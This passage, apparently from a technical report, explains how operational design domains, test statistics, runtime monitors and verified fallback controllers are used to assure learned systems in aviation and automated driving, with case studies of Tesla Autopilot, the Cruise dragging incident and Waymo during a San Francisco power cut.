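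The committee received about 1,800 comments in a ballot that ended in April 2025. It hoped to publish in June 2026, but its web page, EUROCAE's *WG-114*, now lists the end of December as the publication date. The other European documents are unfinished too. EASA (2026) released a third issue of its concept paper for comment in June. *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026) reported in September that EASA had not yet responded to comments on its first proposed rules. A second proposal will apply those rules to particular areas of aviation.

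| Document | Content | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| EASA concept paper, Issue 02 | Guidance for systems that assist or work with people | Published March 2024 |
| EASA concept paper, proposed Issue 03 | Adds reinforcement learning, symbolic AI and advanced automation | Draft of June 2026; comments closed 12 August |
| EASA NPA 2025-07 | First proposed rules on trustworthy AI | Draft of November 2025; comments closed in March |
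| ED-324 / ARP6983 | Industry standard for developing learned components | Draft; target 31 December 2026 |

Applicants don't have to wait for these texts, because EASA can agree special conditions for a project and the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) settles new questions case by case in "issue papers". In one such case, the manufacturer Collins Aerospace proposed a small neural network that suggests a cruising altitude to the pilot. Collins described the network's ODD, training data and test results, and the FAA agreed on the evidence needed for approval. Both sides deliberately chose an easy case, a level D function whose suggestion the pilot can ignore.

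The FAA considers ED-324 too focused on how developers build a model and not focused enough on the model they deliver. It wants measurements of the delivered model, including its expected error, the statistical confidence in its output and its sensitivity to small changes in the input. Bezzecchi and colleagues report that the FAA also classes any output for an input outside the ODD as "unintended behavior". If a van's ODD excluded snow, its model's output in snow would therefore count as unintended even if the van braked correctly.

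Research already extends to levels above C. The FAA technical report *Towards Comprehensive Safety Assurance of a DAL A AI/ML-based Runway Alignment System* (2026) addresses assurance for a learned system at level A, the highest.

### What a clean test record supports

Suppose that a system fails with probability *p* on each trial and that the trials are independent. The probability of *n* trials without a failure is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives the largest failure rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean record:

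(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

*n* · ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

*p* ≈ 3/*n*

The last step uses the approximation ln(1 − *p*) ≈ −*p* for small *p*. If the true failure rate were higher than 3/*n*, a clean record would have less than a 5% chance, so statisticians call 3/*n* the 95% upper bound. For the van's 3,000 clean runs, the bound is about 0.1%. A single failure among them would raise it to almost 0.16%.

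For the braking aid's limit of 2 in 10,000, engineers would need about 15,000 clean trials, which is a large but feasible amount of taxiing. For catastrophic failures, the usual limit in civil aviation is one in a billion flight hours. A single aircraft would take about 340,000 years to fly three billion clean hours, so most of the evidence for level A has to come from sources other than counting trials.

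The trials must also be independent. The braking aid uses a sequence of 12 images to decide whether a sign is present. If glare spoils one image, it will probably spoil the next, so the 12 images are closer to one trial than to twelve. Replaying a recording through a frozen model adds no evidence, since the model gives the same answer every time. If the developer retrains the model after a failure, passing the same tests again is weak evidence because the new version may have learned those cases, so it needs to be tested on new ones.

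The most important condition for an ODD is that the trials come from the same distribution as actual use. Suppose that low sun is permitted, that 30 of the van's 3,000 runs take place in it, and that the van fails on 2% of runs in low sun and never otherwise. The chance that all 30 runs go well is 0.98³⁰, or about 55%, so the developer will quite likely have a clean record and an upper bound of 0.1% on the failure rate. That bound is correct for the tested mix, where the true failure rate is 0.02%. In a bright December, however, 30% of trips might have low sun, and the failure rate would then be 0.6%, six times the bound.

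The calculation is correct. Only the mix of conditions has changed, as it did in the snowy winter week, and an enemy could change it on purpose.

### Covering the combinations

To promise a failure rate that holds for every mix of conditions, a developer would need a bound for each combination. An ODD with ten attributes and three values for each, such as dry, damp and wet for the road surface, has 3¹⁰ = 59,049 combinations. Testing each one 3,000 times would take 177 million trials.

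The van's 3,000 runs can reach at most 5% of these combinations, so coverage, the share of the ODD's conditions with test evidence, is very low. The 0.1% bound is still valid if use resembles the tests. Conversely, a developer could reach full coverage by testing every combination once, but a single clean trial only rules out failure rates above 95% for that combination.

EASA requires test data to cover the whole ODD "with the necessary level of completeness and representativeness" (quoted in Stefani, Christensen and colleagues, *From High-Dimensional Spaces to Verifiable ODD Coverage for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems*, 2026). Completeness means testing every part of the ODD, however rare, while representativeness means testing conditions in proportion to how often they occur in real use. A tester with a fixed budget has to trade one against the other. *Coverage-Driven Verification for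 Safety-by-Design in AI-Based Collision Avoidance Systems* (August 2026) finds no comprehensive process in the literature that satisfies both.

Stefani and colleagues focus on completeness. Their method first groups related attributes, such as the type and intensity of precipitation. It then uses physical laws to remove combinations that cannot occur or cannot matter, and divides the rest into bins, which are finer where the danger is greater. Finally, a program lists every combination of bins without a test. The developer tests those combinations and repeats the check until the list is empty.

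One test of the method used an aircraft collision-avoidance system. Its variables include the other aircraft's relative altitude, both aircraft's rates of climb and the time until they are closest. Divided into 100, 32, 32 and 60 bins, these four variables alone give about 6 million combinations. Many are harmless because the aircraft will pass within seconds and are too far apart in altitude to collide in that time. Removing such combinations cut the space by about 60% without losing any that were relevant to safety.

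A cut of that size would leave the van with about 23,600 combinations, still nearly eight times its number of test runs. One more attribute with three values would triple that number and more than undo the cut. The laws of motion also exclude fewer combinations on a street, since no equation rules out a cyclist carrying a mattress. The authority would have to accept a weaker definition of completeness before the developer could remove combinations that are merely unlikely. Stefani and colleagues treat coverage as a prerequisite for correct behaviour, but coverage cannot guarantee it, because a test may land in a bin without triggering the fault there.

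All these counts depend on the list of attributes, and *Will the real Operating Domain please stand up?* (Ryan and McDermid, 2024) points out that the list depends on human understanding of what varies. A developer can cover all 59,049 combinations and still miss a fault that depends on an attribute nobody listed.

### How many domains, objects and events?

Three values per attribute is a generous simplification. Before Koopman worked on UL 4600, he and Fratrik argued in *How Many Operational Design Domains, Objects, and Events?* (2019) that a developer validating a self-driving car must consider far more than a boundary on a map, including the domain, the objects and events that the car has to recognise and respond to, its manoeuvres, and how it manages its own faults.

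Besides roads and weather, Koopman and Fratrik's account of the domain includes local traffic laws and social norms, the freshness of map data, and temporary rules such as those for a hurricane evacuation. They also want an ODD to state how often its elements are likely to occur, and which are rare but still in scope, such as toll booths and police stops. A reader of Koopman's blog suggested adding an assessment of malicious exploitation.

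Koopman and Fratrik's list of objects includes funeral processions, draught animals, spilled cargo and low-flying aircraft. Their list of events includes a civilian directing traffic, a passenger in distress, an attempted carjacking and a chair put in the road to reserve a parking space. The chair shows why a list of objects is not enough, because a van may recognise it as a chair and still fail to predict that the chair's owner will object if the van moves into the space.

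Koopman and Fratrik give no total and concede that such a list is unlikely to be complete. They offer theirs as the start of a public master list, so that developers at least don't overlook problems others have already found. This aim is modest and sensible, and the prompt lists in UL 4600 serve much the same purpose. But a developer can't learn from a list how many tests each entry needs, or which entries are dangerous in combination.

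One reply is that testers don't need to run every combination, because many are alike. In scenario sampling, they group similar situations and test a few from each group. Stefani and colleagues describe a clustering method that needs far fewer scenarios but ignores interactions between attributes. A tester using it might test rain and low sun separately but never together, and so miss the glare when a wet road reflects the sun. Schallau and Naujokat, software engineers at TU Dortmund University, consider it still an open question whether scenario-based testing can assess an ODD at all.

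Another reply is to test more where the danger is greater. The van's developer could split the 3,000 runs evenly between low sun and all other conditions. If every run went well, the bound would be 0.2% for each half, and so 0.2% for any mix of the two. This is looser than the 0.1% bound for a single mix, but it would still hold in a bright December. The chance that both bounds are correct is about 90%, so a careful developer would add some runs. The trade is worthwhile for a handful of classes, but more classes soon require many more runs, and the method works only if the developer already suspects that low sun is a problem.

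Field feedback can find problems that nobody suspected. ISO/TS 5083 calls for monitoring after release, and EASA advises authorities to ask how an operator will detect drifting data, incidents and unexpected behaviour. A fleet also provides the right sample, because its trips are actual use. A thousand vans making ten trips a day each would complete a million trips in 100 days, and no failures in that time would support a failure rate of about 3 per million trips.

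People on the street bear the risk while this evidence accumulates. A situation that arises once in a million trips will appear about every 100 days, and the first sign that the van mishandles it may be an injury. The record can also miss failures, since the log may show an ordinary trip when the van fails to see a pedestrian who jumps clear. When the developer finds a fault and trains a new version, it has to argue in the safety case how much of the old record still applies.

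## How can a system tell that it has left its domain?

A developer can reduce the risk outside the ODD only if the van detects that it is outside. A component called a runtime monitor checks during operation whether the system is still inside its ODD, or whether its inputs still resemble those used in testing.

A monitor can measure the conditions named in the ODD, compare each image with the training images, or look for signs of error in what the model does with an image. Separate research communities developed these checks. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (Dario, Chenevier et al., 2026) combines the three in one scheme and tests them on a program that finds the runway in images from a landing aircraft.

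### Measuring named conditions

An ODD monitor compares instrument readings, such as position, temperature and light, with the limits in the ODD document. Its rules are short and explicit, so engineers can verify it much as they verify ordinary software. It also works without the model, so the model's mistakes cannot affect it.

*Approaching Safety-Argumentation-by-Design* (Loba, Graubohm and colleagues, 2025) sets out what a developer has to show, using the example of driverless trucks whose ODD excludes heavy snowfall. The truck must measure each condition correctly, recognise when the values mean it has left its ODD, and carry out the manoeuvre that brings it to a safe stop. After release, the manufacturer can track how often trucks fail to detect heavy snow and how often a triggered manoeuvre ends in a safe stop.

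A correct measurement may still come too late. Fraunhofer's *Safety Implications of transitioning through ODDs* describes an automated car following another on a motorway. German drivers learn to keep a gap in metres equal to half their speed in km/h, or 50 m at 100 km/h. When it starts to rain, the safe gap grows at once, but the car needs time to drop back. The paper therefore uses thresholds for the car's braking capability and for the time it needs to become safe again to determine whether it drives on or stops. The van's developer could also build in a margin, for instance by slowing the van at 2 mm of rain per hour when the limit is 2.5 mm.

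An ODD monitor misses any condition that the ODD doesn't name or that no instrument measures. The van would pass every check in its table on the clear winter morning with low sun. A smear on the lens would also go undetected.

### Comparing inputs with the training data

Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection tests whether an input could plausibly have come from the same distribution as the training data. A simple detector measures a few properties of each picture, such as brightness, and flags values that were rare in training. It could catch both the glare and the smear, even though the ODD lists neither.

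Changes of content are harder to detect than changes of appearance. A picture of a horse on a sunny street has ordinary brightness, so a detector has to interpret the scene to flag it. Detectors also miss familiar-looking pictures that the model gets wrong, and flag unfamiliar ones that it handles well. Some of those flags are justified. *The Invisible Gorilla Effect in Out-of-distribution Detection* (2026) argues that a system should reject a picture if the change of appearance hides the evidence needed for a decision, as when snow hides a kerb. It also accepts that there is no agreed line between such changes and the ones a model should tolerate.

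Slow changes need a different test from sudden ones. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) contrasts a lighting failure in a warehouse with plants growing around a farm robot. Each picture of the plants may look normal, but an average over many pictures can reveal the drift. Suppose brightness normally varies by about 10 units from picture to picture and the average shifts by 1 unit. That shift is too small to detect in one picture, but the average of 10,000 independent pictures normally varies by only 10/√10,000 = 0.1 units, so a shift of 1 unit stands out.

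### Checking what the model does

The remaining check uses the model's outputs or internal values. A monitor can reject answers given with low confidence, compare several models, or test whether successive answers are consistent. For example, a pedestrian who disappears for one picture and then returns was probably there all along. Dario and colleagues call this out-of-model-scope monitoring, where a model's scope is the set of inputs it gets right. It can catch errors on ordinary-looking pictures that the other two checks miss.

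It misses errors that are confident and consistent. The van's model may mistake the reflection in a mirrored shopfront for a street in every picture until the van has passed. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) explain why confidence is a poor guide in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*. A model trained to tell trucks from cars may confidently label a dog as a truck, because the dog happens to share some of the features that separate trucks from cars. The model's confidence reflects how much better one label fits than the other, and it never learned what distinguishes either from everything else.

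### All three monitors on a runway detector

Dario and colleagues used LARD, a public dataset of landing pictures. Their ODD requires clear daylight, a fully visible runway with distinctive markings, and an aircraft inside a "landing cone". The cone extends from 0.08 to 3 nautical miles from the runway and limits the aircraft's descent angle, sideways offset and tilt. Of the 12,212 synthetic training pictures, 7,868 (64%) fell inside the cone, and the researchers discarded the rest. They trained a small object detector on pictures of 22 runways, used five more for validation, and tested it on 2,212 synthetic pictures of 79 other runways. A picture counted as an error if the detector missed the runway, placed its box too inaccurately or marked something that was not a runway.

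The ODD monitor compared the aircraft's position and tilt with the cone. It could not check the weather, because the dataset has no weather records. The OOD monitor measured brightness, colour saturation, the amount of edge detail and entropy (roughly, how varied the pixel values are), and rejected pictures with extreme values. The model monitor recorded the ranges of internal values behind correct detections in training. It then rejected detections whose values fell outside those ranges.

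The table gives the results as percentages of all test pictures, except for the last column, which follows from the others.

| Monitors | Errors rejected | Errors let through | Correct results rejected | Error rate among accepted pictures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 20.2 | 0 | 20.2% |
| ODD | 4.6 | 15.6 | 15.9 | 19.6% |
| OOD | 4.1 | 16.1 | 15.0 | 19.9% |
| Model | 4.0 | 16.2 | 6.6 | 18.1% |
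| ODD and model | 7.4 | 12.7 | 20.3 | 17.6% |
| All three | 9.7 | 10.5 | 31.1 | 17.7% |

Together, the monitors rejected almost half of the errors, and each caught some that the others missed. But they also rejected 39% of the correct results, and the error rate among the pictures they accepted fell only from 20.2% to 17.7%. Accepted errors as a share of all pictures fell further, from 20.2% to 10.5%, but mostly because the system used fewer pictures. Discarding 41% of them at random would have lowered that share to about 12%. Dario and colleagues conclude that systems with such monitors are not yet available often enough for safety-critical use.

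This measure is harsh on the ODD monitor, which is meant to reject pictures taken in conditions the approval does not cover, even if the detector would have worked on them. The researchers also judged each picture separately, so the monitors could not benefit from comparing successive pictures.

In a second experiment, the researchers degraded the test pictures with extra brightness, defocus, frosted blur, fog or random noise, at three strengths each. They left the recorded position and tilt unchanged, so the ODD monitor could not detect the degradation. The OOD monitor did far better, rejecting every picture with the strongest noise, where the detector was wrong on 81.6% of pictures. The model monitor caught errors on only 4.7% of those pictures. One likely reason is that it checks the boxes the detector draws, so it has nothing to check when the detector finds no runway.

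The OOD monitor also did poorly at separating the detector's errors from its correct results. In the thickest fog it rejected about 95% of pictures, although the detector was right on 71% of them. It largely missed medium-strength frosted blur, where the detector failed on 38.6% of pictures and the monitor caught errors on only 6.0%.

### Detectors under more realistic shift

Researchers can add artificial fog and noise to any picture, but good results on these pictures may not carry over to the road. *ODP-Bench* (2025) compared ten methods for predicting a model's performance on shifted data, using 29 datasets and 1,444 trained models. The methods worked on some kinds of shift, including artificial corruptions, but not on every complex real-world shift. Real pictures of bad weather are also scarce. *Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving* (2026) notes that one established test set, Foggy Driving,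 has 101 pictures. By the 3/*n* rule, a monitor that flagged all 101 could still miss up to about 3% of foggy scenes.

Li and colleagues tested confidence-based detectors on 14 image models. With the threshold set to accept 95% of familiar pictures, the detectors also accepted an average of more than 60% of unfamiliar ones. Detection improved only slowly as models got larger. Even with the largest model, a classifier trained on both kinds of picture could not fully separate them.

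The task becomes easier if the monitor learns to predict a particular failure. In *Knowledge-Guided Failure Prediction*, Zimmermann, Holzbach and Lerch (2026) trained a monitor on pictures labelled by whether an object detector had missed a person. They measured its performance by AUROC, the probability that a monitor gives a higher failure score to a random picture with a missed person than to a random picture without one. Guessing scores 50%. On ordinary photographs, the trained monitor scored 93%, while three standard out-of-distribution (OOD) detectors scored between 52% and 54%. The comparison favours the trained monitor because the others were given only pictures without missed people. On six kinds of unusual picture, from cartoons to bad weather, the trained monitor's average AUROC fell to 80%.

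The practical gain in bad weather was small. The monitor's threshold allowed 5% false alarms on ordinary photographs. Among the ordinary photographs it accepted, the object detector found 84.5% of people, compared with 64.3% without the monitor. In the bad-weather pictures, the share of people found rose only from 66.1% to 71.4%.

No detector is best everywhere. *One Model, Many Behaviors* (2026), a study of 56 models, found that a detector can be stable on one kind of shift and unreliable on another. In *Level, Sharpness, and Corpus* (2026), the best detector changed with the type of picture, and also when researchers replaced only the underlying model. *SABRE* (2026) describes confidence-based detectors that did well on everyday photographs but worse than chance on medical images of tissue, where they rated normal samples as stranger than real outliers. An authority should therefore approve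 a monitor together with a particular model. If the developer retrains the van's model, the old test results for its monitor may no longer apply.

*A Machine Learning Perspective on Automated Driving Corner Cases* (2025) found that light fog was hard to detect but did little harm to the models' performance, while denser fog did more harm and was easier to detect. If this were generally true, the exits that monitors miss would mostly be those that matter least. The frosted blur in the runway experiment is a counterexample, at least for a monitor that measures only four simple properties.

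### Why most alarms may be false

Even a good monitor gives mostly false alarms if exits are rare. Suppose that 1 mission in 100 leaves the ODD, and that the monitor catches 95% of exits and gives a false alarm on 5% of the other missions. In 10,000 missions there are 100 exits, and the monitor catches 95 of them. It also gives 495 false alarms on the 9,900 missions that stay inside. The share of alarms that are true is

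P(exit | alarm) = 95 / (95 + 495) ≈ 16%

About five alarms in six are therefore false. Even catching all 100 exits would raise the share of true alarms to only 17%. To make half the alarms true, the developer would have to reduce the false-alarm rate from 5% to about 1%. Li and colleagues measured a catch rate of under 40% at a 5% false-alarm rate, and at that catch rate fewer than 8% of alarms would be true.

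Only 5 of the 9,410 missions without an alarm left the ODD, so when no alarm sounds, the probability of an exit falls from 1 in 100 to about 1 in 1,900.

The same alarm is also more likely to be true when exits are common. If snow is forecast and 30% of missions are likely to leave the ODD, 89% of alarms will be true. An operator who knows the forecast can therefore interpret an alarm better than one who relies on the monitor alone.

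Whether the false alarms are acceptable depends on their consequences. A person who receives them may start to ignore them, which is known as alarm fatigue. An automatic van will stop at every alarm, and a van stopped in traffic is a hazard. In the earlier example, the van harmed someone on 1 in 100 trips outside the ODD. At that rate, this monitor reduces the total risk only if fewer than about 1 in 600 stops harm someone.

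The 5% false-alarm rate must also apply to the whole mission. If the monitor made 30 independent checks per mission at 5% each, 79% of ordinary missions would have at least one false alarm. The real figure would be lower because successive images are not independent. Even so, developers often require several alarms in a row before the system reacts, which delays the response. A van travelling at 50 km/h covers another 14 m if it waits one second for confirmation.

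### Handing over to a verified controller

When a monitor gives an alarm, something other than the learned model has to act. The usual design is called Simplex. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) lists its parts: a high-performance learned controller, a runtime monitor, a simpler verified controller, and a mechanism that switches between the two controllers. *GURU* (2026) traces the design to Sha's 2001 work and notes its later use in aircraft flight control and in spacecraft.

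A learned controller acts while the system is in a safe region, the set of situations from which a verified controller could still recover. If the system nears the edge of that region, the verified controller takes over. Engineers then don't have to prove anything about the learned controller, but the region limits how freely it may act. Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2026) enlarge the region for mobile robots by providing several verified controllers and choosing between them according to the context (*Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification*).

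Verifying the controller is not enough if the obstacle detector is a learned model too. Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues (2026), in *Synergistic Simplex*, build on an earlier design that adds a second, conventional obstacle detector. This one uses lidar, which measures distances with laser light. Geometry guarantees that it detects an obstacle of height *y* at distance *x* if

*y* ≥ *kx* + *b*

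where *k* and *b* depend on the sensor and the algorithm. Suppose, with invented values, that *k* is 0.02 and *b* is 0.1 m. The detector is then certain to find an obstacle 0.5 m tall from 20 m away, and the vehicle is safe if it can stop within 20 m. With dry-road braking of 7 m/s², and ignoring reaction time, it can do so from about 60 km/h. On snow, with braking of 2 m/s², it can do so only from about 32 km/h. A speed limit calculated for dry roads would therefore be unsafe on snow, even though the obstacle detector worked perfectly.

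The verified part thus has its own conditions. Bansal and colleagues state that theirs requires working sensors, obstacles that do not move towards the vehicle, and software that stays within its stated limits. Crossing traffic remains an open problem.

In the earlier design, the vehicle brakes to a full stop whenever the learned model has missed a critical obstacle, which causes many unnecessary stops. Bansal and colleagues first let the learned planner try to find a safe path around the obstacle. They also let the safety layer use the learned model's lane detection to ignore obstacles in distant lanes. Their proof allows this if neither lane detection nor obstacle detection depends on the other's output. The guarantee covers cases where only obstacle detection fails. Snow can hide both the lane markings and a parked white car, and when both functions fail, the new design is somewhat riskier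 than the earlier one. The main tests took place in a simulator, in clear daylight and without traffic, so they did not include this case.

### Safety nets for collision avoidance

A safety net takes over from a neural network only on inputs where engineers know the network is wrong. *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (Christensen, Stefani and colleagues, 2026) develops one for simplified versions of ACAS X, an aircraft collision-avoidance system. ACAS X uses a large table that gives the best advice for each kind of encounter. Even a reduced table would need at least 4 GiB of memory, while a recent flight computer has 512 MB. A neural network can store nearly the same information in far less space, but it gets some entries wrong, and wrong advice could turn one aircraft towards another.

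The researchers trained networks on every entry in the table, then tested them on the same entries and stored the correct advice wherever the networks were wrong. During flight, the system matches the encounter to the nearest entry and uses the stored correction if there is one. Otherwise, it uses the network's advice.

| | Horizontal system | Vertical system |
|---|---|---|
| Networks | 40 | 9 |
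| Table entries per network | 53,792 | 4,053,465 |
| Entries the networks get right | 99.65% | 97.77% |
| Total size, with corrections | 4.76 MiB | 222.83 MiB |

The combined system matches the table on every entry, however poor the networks are, because a worse network only needs more corrections. In the vertical system, the roughly 800,000 corrections take up more than 99% of the space. Both systems answer in less than a tenth of a millisecond, while ACAS X updates its advice about once a second.

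The guarantee holds only for the encounters listed in the table. Real encounters fall between entries, and the system treats each as the nearest entry. The horizontal version also assumes that both aircraft fly at 200 feet per second. Its networks have no input for speed, so a faster intruder would get advice meant for a slower one unless a separate ODD monitor checked the speed. The full ACAS Xu, the version for uncrewed aircraft, would need about 1.2 billion entries for each part of the system, so its safety net would be much larger.

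The method works because the correct answer is known for every entry (in Pai's terms, *g* is known). The van's developer has no table of correct answers for camera images.

### Does a learned monitor need a domain of its own?

One objection to learned monitors is that they are also frozen models trained on limited examples, so they may fail on the very inputs they are supposed to flag. Christensen and colleagues left neural OOD detectors out of their method for deriving an ODD from data because such a detector "would itself require another ODD".

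Training the monitor on examples from outside the ODD helps it detect only exits that resemble those examples. Li and colleagues trained a model to recognise keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as examples of "anything else". It correctly classified bottles and cans as "anything else", but not hamsters and mice, which look more like porcupines than like cups.

A monitor that sometimes fails can still help, as long as it fails on different inputs from the model. If the van's model misreads 30% of pictures of snow at dusk and the monitor independently misses a fifth of those errors, 6% of the pictures lead to an undetected error. If both fail on the same pictures, the monitor is useless. Developers can make this less likely by using a different sensor or different training data. Zimmermann and colleagues compare the internal values of their object detector with those of a separately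 trained general vision model. The monitor treats a picture as safe only if the two sets of values match closely. Unrelated values almost never match, so a picture that disrupts either model's values should normally trigger an alarm. The fall from 93% to 80% on unusual pictures shows that this only partly works, and the researchers warn that someone could alter a picture to fool both models.

The chain of monitors can also end with an untrained check, such as a thermometer. A thermometer has an operating range too, but its manufacturer can state it in one line and test it in a laboratory. A cautious developer would therefore use instruments to enforce as much of the ODD as possible, and treat a learned monitor as extra protection with a measured miss rate.

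### Exits that leave no trace in the sensors

A second objection is that no monitor can recognize an exit from the ODD that leaves its sensor readings unchanged. Suppose a film of ice makes the road look merely wet, and the van has no sensor for grip. Its readings are then the same inside the ODD and outside it, so any monitor using them will raise alarms equally often in both cases. A monitor with a 5% false alarm rate will catch only 5% of such exits. An attacker may be able to cause exits like this deliberately by keeping the readings normal.

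The developer can respond by adding sensors. The degraded runway pictures could not be detected from the position data, but most were obvious from the pictures themselves. A van could estimate grip from small differences in wheel speed, or receive road temperatures from a weather service. Loba and colleagues suggest changing the sensors or narrowing the ODD if trucks fail to recognise heavy snow.

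Narrowing the ODD works best when the new limit applies to something the vehicle can measure. The van's ODD requires an air temperature of at least 3 °C, which a thermometer can check, while a rule against ice would need a sensor the van does not have. The temperature limit keeps the van in the depot on many cold, dry days when it could have driven safely. It also doesn't exclude ice completely, because a road can be colder than the air above it.

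Some departures from the domain can only be detected afterwards. The manufacturer can compare the van's logs with weather records to count how often the van drove through snow without raising an alarm, then use the result to correct the miss rate in the safety case. For other conditions, such as a temporary traffic rule that nobody entered in the map, there may be no independent record to compare with.

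## What has happened when fielded systems left the conditions they were built for?

Accident investigators and regulators have reconstructed several ODD exits in detail. An exit is noticed if the system or its user recognises, in time to act, that conditions no longer match those the system was built for. A good monitor detects exits that would otherwise go unnoticed, but a system can still respond badly to a problem it has detected, as a robotaxi did when it met floodwater in Texas in 2026.

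### Tesla Autopilot on roads with crossing traffic

In May 2016, a Tesla on Autopilot hit a lorry that had turned across a Florida highway, and the Tesla's driver died. Autopilot is a Level 2 system, so the driver has to supervise it. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US accident investigator, found that Tesla had warned owners not to use it on divided roads with occasional junctions, like this one. According to PropertyCasualty360 (2017), the software still allowed automated steering at up to 90 mph. Axios' *Tesla's safeguards 'lacking' in self-driving car crash* (2017) reported that the car's collision-avoidance systems did not help because they were not designed to detect crossing or turning traffic.

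The limit was sensible, but it existed only as a warning. Engineers could have enforced it with a simple check, because satellite positioning and a digital map are usually enough to distinguish a motorway from a road with junctions. The NTSB recommended that carmakers build in such safeguards. It also asked the regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), to develop a way to verify that they had done so. NHTSA (2020) replied three years later, after the NTSB had repeated that request.

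NHTSA began investigating Tesla's Autopilot in 2021, after crashes into emergency vehicles. Fortune (2022) reported that the agency had found drivers using the system in areas where its capabilities were limited. NHTSA's *Additional Information Regarding EA22002* (2024) covers 956 crashes between January 2018 and August 2023 in which Autopilot had allegedly been in use. Investigators excluded 377 because the evidence was unclear, another vehicle was at fault, or Autopilot was not fully engaged or was unrelated to the crash. In 211 of the remaining 579, the front of the Tesla struck a vehicle, person or object in its path, and these crashes killed 14 people. In another 145, the car lost traction on a slippery surface such as a wet road.

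An attentive driver would have had time to react to many of these hazards. In 59 of the 109 frontal crashes with enough data, the hazard was visible for at least five seconds before impact, which is about 155 m of road at 70 mph. In 82% of the cases where investigators could establish the driver's response, the driver did not brake or braked less than a second before impact. Neither the system nor the driver responded in time, and the driver is a Level 2 system's only fallback.

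A fatal crash in Warrenton, Virginia, in July 2023 closely resembled the one in Florida seven years earlier. A Tesla travelling at highway speed struck a lorry that was turning across its path. Drivers could still use Autopilot on a rural highway with cross traffic.

NHTSA gave more weight to what drivers predictably do than to the defense a manufacturer could make, that it warned its customers and that a Level 2 driver is responsible for watching the road. NHTSA's *EA22002 Close Resume* concluded that foreseeable misuse had played an apparent role in at least 13 fatal crashes. It also called Tesla an industry outlier because the company combined weak checks on the driver's attention with permissive operating limits.

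Tesla recalled every model with Autopilot in December 2023 and updated the software, mainly to keep drivers attentive. NHTSA closed its investigation in April 2024 and opened another into whether the update was adequate. The NTSB had instead recommended limiting where the system works. NTSB's *Investigative Outcomes and Recommendations* still lists that recommendation under two numbers and notes a closure in September 2024. In January 2026, Tesla stopped offering Autopilot's steering function on new cars in North America, but cars already on the road kept it.

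### A fallback that dragged a pedestrian

On 2 October 2023, a driverless taxi belonging to Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, ran over a pedestrian in San Francisco, stopped, and then dragged her 20 feet while trying to pull over. *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (Koopman, 2024) reconstructs the sequence from two reports Cruise commissioned, one by the law firm Quinn Emanuel and one by the engineering consultancy Exponent.

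| Seconds from impact | Event |
|---|---|
| −7.9 | The pedestrian enters a crosswalk ahead of the robotaxi, which is accelerating through 5.5 mph |
| −5.3 | She leaves the robotaxi's lane; it has reached 13.5 mph |
| −2.9 | A human driver in the next lane hits her at 21.7 mph |
| −0.78 | She enters the robotaxi's lane, 21.5 feet ahead of it |
| 0 | The robotaxi hits her at 18.6 mph and registers a side impact |
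| 1.78 | It stops with her underneath |
| 1.83 | It starts to pull over |
| 8.8 | It stops for good |

The robotaxi accelerated towards the crosswalk because a learned model predicted that the pedestrian would be out of the way in time. Even when she came back into its lane, immediate braking would have avoided the collision. The fallback then turned the collision into a dragging. It was meant to bring the robotaxi to a minimal risk condition, a stable stopped state, by moving it out of traffic, which is reasonable after a minor side impact.

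It is debatable whether the robotaxi had left its ODD. California had authorised Cruise to run driverless cars, and the investigators mentioned no environmental factor as a contributing cause. But the pull-over manoeuvre also required that nobody be under the car, which the robotaxi could not reliably check. The car's body blocked the lidar's view of the area beside and beneath it. A side camera showed the pedestrian's feet and lower legs throughout, but the software neither classified nor tracked them after the collision.

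According to Fox Business' *Analysis reveals how GM's Cruise robotaxi struck and dragged pedestrian 20 feet*, Exponent found that the robotaxi had wrongly determined the pedestrian's location, its own location, and which part of the car had hit her. Exponent found no faulty hardware or software, so this was the kind of hazard that ISO 21448 covers.

After the impact, the robotaxi waited a twentieth of a second before moving again. Remote assistants connected within five seconds of the impact, but by then the car was already pulling over. It eventually stopped because one of its wheels was spinning against the woman's body, and it detected that it was not moving normally without identifying the cause. Otherwise it might have dragged her up to 100 feet.

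The woman was seriously injured but survived. California suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October. Cruise acknowledged that one reason was the state's accusation that the company had not disclosed the dragging at a meeting the day after the crash. Cruise then recalled 950 vehicles. Its new software would have kept the car stationary in the same situation, according to NHTSA's *PE23018 Close Resume* (2025). By the time NHTSA closed the case, Cruise had gone out of business.

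Koopman suspects that earlier complaints about stranded robotaxis blocking traffic had encouraged Cruise to move its cars quickly. He recommends waiting briefly for remote assistance after any collision, even if that holds up traffic.

### Waymo in a power cut

A vehicle that waits for a remote assistant depends on one being free. On 20 December 2025, a power cut hit nearly a third of San Francisco and put traffic lights out across the city. Waymo's robotaxis treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but sometimes ask a remote assistant to confirm that it is safe to go. Waymo reports in *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) that its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but concedes that a spike in requests created a backlog, which left some cars waiting and added to the congestion.

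The cars had few problems during the first hours of the outage, but the backlog built up from about 5 p.m. A queue can grow quickly once requests arrive faster than assistants can answer them. Suppose, with invented figures, that 20 assistants each answer four requests a minute, or 80 in total. If 100 requests arrive every minute, the queue grows by 20 a minute. After half an hour, 600 cars are waiting, and a new request takes seven and a half minutes to reach an assistant. At 75 requests a minute, there would be hardly any queue.

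The cars detected the dark traffic signals, which they were designed to handle, but remote assistance faced conditions beyond its design. Waymo had introduced the confirmation requests early in its deployment, and they had worked in smaller outages. An ODD written for a single car would normally not cover how many other cars are requesting help at the same moment, so each car can be inside its ODD while the fleet as a whole is in trouble.

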